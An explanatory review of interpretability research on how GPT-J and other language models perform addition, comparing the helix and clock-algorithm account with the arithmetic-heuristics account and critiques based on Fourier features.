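GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, learned ordinary addition, in which sums don't wrap around, while learning to predict text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark applied the cosine-fitting method to this model. They gave it all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99, each after the instruction "Output ONLY a number", and it answered 80.5% of them correctly.

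### Numbers on a helix

They began with the hidden state, the vector that the model keeps for each word or number and updates at every layer. After the first layer, the states for the numbers 0 to 360 contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 (the period is the number of steps in one cycle). For the numbers 0 to 99, the main direction of variation was also close to a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula:

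h(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The matrix C maps these nine functions to a hidden state. With a single period, the numbers would wind around a line like a coiled spring, so the researchers call the shape a helix. With four periods, each period has its own circle, and all four share the line. The researchers included the period of 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

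To test the helix, the researchers ran the model on two sums with different first numbers. In the second run, they replaced the first number's state with the helix's fit to that state from the first run, and measured how much this raised the logit of the first run's answer. For comparison, they repeated the test with the real state from the first run, a reconstruction from its nine largest principal components, and a nine-term polynomial fit.

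| Task | Real state | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

(Each value is the rise in the logit at the layer where the replacement worked best.)

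On addition, the helix achieved 86% of the real state's effect and the principal components achieved 74%. Principal components explain at least as much variance as any other nine-dimensional fit, so the helix had the larger effect even though its R² was no higher. Fits to a shuffled order of the numbers had no such effect, and helices fitted on 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%.

The straight line in the helix also shows that a high R² can guarantee little. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the number states with an R² of 0.997, then tried to compute sums by adding positions along it. They got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets over 80%. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 29, so an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number's position, which is too large to reliably distinguish answers that are 1 apart.

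The researchers propose that GPT-J adds by running the clock algorithm at each period. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. At some layers, a helix in a + b reproduced the effect of the last position's hidden state better than 27 principal components did. But the researchers could not isolate the clock's central step, which turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b.

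### A formula with 27 parameters

For each neuron, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the preactivation with

N(a, b) = Σ over t of [c(t) t + Σ over T of c(T, t) cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T)],

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the four periods. That gives three slopes and twelve cosines, each with an amplitude and a shift, or 27 parameters. Four of them are redundant. The slope for a + b adds nothing to the slopes for a and b. A wave of period 2 only alternates between two opposite values at whole numbers, so its amplitude and shift together act as one parameter, and there are three such waves.

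The formula's remaining 23 parameters are too few to fit 10,000 arbitrary preactivations. The formula would explain only about 0.2% of the variance in independent noise. If a neuron's preactivation were the sum of a value from a random table for a and a value from a random table for b, the formula would explain about 8%.

The researchers found the parameters by gradient descent, which can stop short of the best fit. With the periods fixed in advance, least squares would have avoided this problem.

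They found that neurons with larger effects on the answer tended to have lower errors. They reported the error as NRMSE, the typical size of the residual divided by a measure of the neuron's scale, but didn't say which measure they used. If it was the standard deviation, then R² = 1 − NRMSE², and an error of 0.1 means an R² of 0.99. If it was the range from the lowest to the highest value, the same error means an R² of only 0.84 for a neuron that adds two equal cosines. So their errors can't be converted to R² or compared with the values for small networks.

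### Choosing neurons by their effect

GPT-J has too many neurons to test one at a time, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used attribution patching. For two runs with different answers, this method estimates a neuron's effect as

(its value in one run − its value in the other) × (the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron).

One gradient calculation estimates every neuron's effect on the output. The estimates assume that the output changes in proportion to the neuron's activation, so they can be wrong when the activation changes a lot. The paper gives the number of neurons as 27 × 16,384, but the 4,587 neurons it selected are 1% of 28 × 16,384, which matches GPT-J's 28 layers.

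The researchers checked the selection by setting every neuron except the 4,587 selected ones to its mean. The model still completed about 80% of the prompts. The selected group therefore provides most of what the model needs from its neurons on these prompts, though some neurons in the group may be unnecessary.

Selecting neurons before fitting them strengthens the causal claim. A search of all the neurons for good cosine fits would certainly have found some, but those neurons might have had no influence on the answer. Here the researchers selected neurons by their estimated effect, regardless of how well a cosine fit them, so any good fits describe neurons that already appeared to matter. The selection doesn't make the formula correct, however, because the same neurons might also follow a different formula.

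They then replaced the selected neurons' preactivations with the fitted curves and kept all other neurons at their means. The fitted curves gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real preactivations. A figure caption in the paper describes the fits more generously, calling them about as effective as the real preactivations.

The 75% is mainly evidence about how the model converts a representation of the sum into an answer, rather than how it computes the sum. The fitted curves for late neurons include waves in a + b, which the formula calculates from the true sum. Inserting these curves therefore supplies the sum, whether or not layers 14 to 18 computed it. About 700 neurons account for 80% of the selected neurons' direct effect on the logits, and 84% of those 700 are after layer 18. Replacing only the neurons in layers 14 to 18, and letting the later ones respond, would test the addition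 itself.

### The missing quarter

The model lost about a fifth of its correct answers when the researchers set 99% of its neurons to their means. Many of the remaining correct answers probably had only small leads over the alternatives, so modest errors in the cosine curves could overturn them. The lost performance therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the neurons, or a quarter of their variance, follows some other rule.

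Some of the loss may come from terms the formula leaves out. Multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb) gives waves of equal amplitude in a + b and a − b, but the formula includes only the first. It also has no waves with periods of 2.5 or 3⅓, which it would need to fit a neuron that responds sharply to a single units digit.

The published formula has no constant either. On this grid, its slopes and waves can approximate a constant only to within about a quarter of the constant's size. That error would matter for any neuron whose mean is large compared with its variation. Refitting by least squares with a constant and with waves in a − b would take little compute and would show how much of the loss is avoidable.

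### How GPT-J differs from a modular addition network

The p² pairs are all the possible inputs to a network for modular addition, but the 10,000 sums are a tiny part of what GPT-J can receive, and the helix may not extend far beyond them. The number states jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. They used one wording of the prompt for GPT-J's sums and report no test of the neuron fits on held-out sums. Computing R² with the fitted parameters frozen, on a differently worded prompt or on sums with three-digit numbers, would show whether the curves describe the neurons in general.

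The helix is less successful on other tasks. In the table above, it does worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, and only matches the polynomial on division. The researchers acknowledge that the number states probably contain structure that the helix misses.

Neurons in small networks mostly have one frequency each, and their output phases follow a simple, checkable rule, whereas GPT-J's neurons can combine four periods and have no hand-built solution like Gromov's to be compared with. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a neuron's strongest period in a + b often matched the strongest period in the answers it promotes, but they describe these output patterns as "complex and not well modeled by simple trigonometric functions".

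The same neurons may also have other uses in ordinary text, which R² on addition prompts does not measure. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier ablation studies in which removing arithmetic neurons badly damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. This suggests some specialization, at least in the neurons those studies selected.

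GPT-J's mistakes give some independent support for periodic logits. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. If we score each possible answer by adding four equal waves with the periods of the helix, the correct answer scores 4, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81, and an answer off by 1 scores 1.12.

### A collection of heuristics

A few months before the helix paper, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had explained arithmetic neurons very differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that a language model adds by combining many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180, rather than by following a single procedure. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of suitable answers, and the correct answer ends up with the highest logit because it fits many patterns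 at once.

They mainly studied Llama3-8B and repeated their main experiments on GPT-J and two other models. They also selected neurons by effect, keeping 200 in each of 16 layers. For each neuron and each proposed pattern, they counted the prompts that match the pattern, took the same number of prompts that activate the neuron most, and accepted the pattern if the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. For patterns in the answer, they weighted the activations by how strongly the neuron promotes the correct answer before ranking the prompts. This procedure matched 91% of the selected neurons to at least one pattern.

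The account has advantages over the helix. It covers subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition, and it includes neurons that no wave fits well. It also predicts which prompts the model should get wrong more often when certain neurons are removed. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching prompts by an average of 29%, from a baseline of 95%, and usually lowered it less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues found that removing neurons chosen by a prompt's patterns reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns.

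Still, many of these patterns are periodic, and the helix formula would fit some of them well. The table gives the R² that the formula, with a constant added, would reach for neurons that output 1 when a pattern holds and 0 otherwise.

| Pattern, for numbers from 0 to 99 | R² of the helix formula |
|---|---|
| a is even | 100% |
| a is even and b is odd | 100% |
| a leaves a given remainder when divided by 5 | 50% |
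| a has a given units digit | 56% |
| a is below 50 | 88% |
| a and b are equal | 1% |

Conversely, a neuron that follows a perfect cosine of period 10 in a, with its peak at a whole number, is most active on exactly the prompts where a has one particular units digit. It would pass the overlap test with a perfect score, because that test uses only the order of the prompts, not the shape of the curve. Under either method, some neurons that perfectly fit the other account would therefore pass.

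The two groups also examined opposite sides of the nonlinear function. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted preactivations, while Nikankin and colleagues classified activations. Suppose a preactivation is a cosine of period 10 minus 0.9. The cosine is 1 at its peak and 0.81 one step away, so after ReLU the neuron is active for a single units digit. It is an exact wave before ReLU and an exact heuristic after it. (GPT-J uses a smoother function than ReLU, but the effect is similar.)

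Even the removal experiments don't clearly distinguish between the accounts. If many neurons with different phases add up to a wave in the logits, removing those that peak at one units digit will mostly harm answers with that digit. Neurons that respond to ranges or to equal operands, and the unequal effects of removal on different operations, are better evidence against a purely periodic account. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

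Nikankin and colleagues also cite imperfect accuracy as a sign that the model uses no robust algorithm. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right in their tests, with operands up to 300 and no instruction in the prompt. But a model could also make mistakes because it runs the clock algorithm with noisy waves. They accept that Fourier features (the waves in a model's number representations) contribute to how it adds, but call this a partial view.

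The accounts differ mainly on whether the model first forms a representation of a + b that later layers use, or many neurons promote answers directly from patterns in the operands. Researchers can test this by intervening on the sum partway through the model, but not by fitting curves to individual neurons.

### Evidence from newer models

Feucht and colleagues ran swaps between tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, and the results support the idea that the model forms an intermediate representation of the sum. But several of the 28 neurons they identified also look like heuristics. The neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to its own pair of directions in the hidden state. Within a group, the neurons' contributions add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum at that period.

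Two neurons in the period-2 group respond to whether the numbers are odd or even. When the researchers set just those two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This result supports describing the neurons either as parity heuristics or as the period-2 part of a Fourier representation. The researchers identified the groups from average activity and output directions rather than by fitting a formula to each neuron, so their results don't replicate the GPT-J fits.

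There seems to be no published replication of those fits on any model. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found helices for single numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, but a helix in a + b described its later states less well than GPT-J's. They suspect that Llama's gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums, make it more likely to use other methods. This is a little surprising, since the clock requires multiplying two waves. In a forum post about the paper, Kantamneni writes that language models probably combine several algorithms.

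Other papers study waves in number representations rather than in individual neurons. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already reported such waves, and found that attention layers handle high-frequency features such as parity, while layers of neurons approximate the answer's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead found that in GPT-J, attention mostly moves information and the neurons do most of the computation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found a circular layout in Gemma 2 2B for three-digit sums, so circles are not confined to small numbers.

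Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most serious recent criticism of treating peaks in a Fourier spectrum as evidence that a model can use the waves. In *Convergent Evolution*, they found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and set of word embeddings they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

They then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and used a linear probe to predict each number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 96 modulo 2 and 85 modulo 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer but scored no better than chance.

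One of their constructions shows how this can happen. Each number n = 10m + r, where r is its last digit, has the one-dimensional embedding Ar + Bm. The power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on A. Numbers with the same last digit lie close together when B is small, but increasing B can make these groups overlap so much that a linear probe can hardly separate them, even though the power at those periods stays the same.

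Fu and colleagues direct this criticism at Nanda and colleagues, among others, but it is only partly fair because Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. The evidence for the GPT-J helix isn't limited to the spectrum either, since inserting the helix into the model restored most of the effect on the answer. But the criticism does apply to one argument for the neuron formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the selected neurons' most common periods match the four in the helix, but this match is weak evidence when the same periods appear in raw number counts.

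A usable wave may not be enough for reliable addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes models whose internal information about last digits improved, as measured by probes for remainders modulo 10, but whose accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits. Longer numbers are also harder to represent, so the failure doesn't show which part of the computation broke down.
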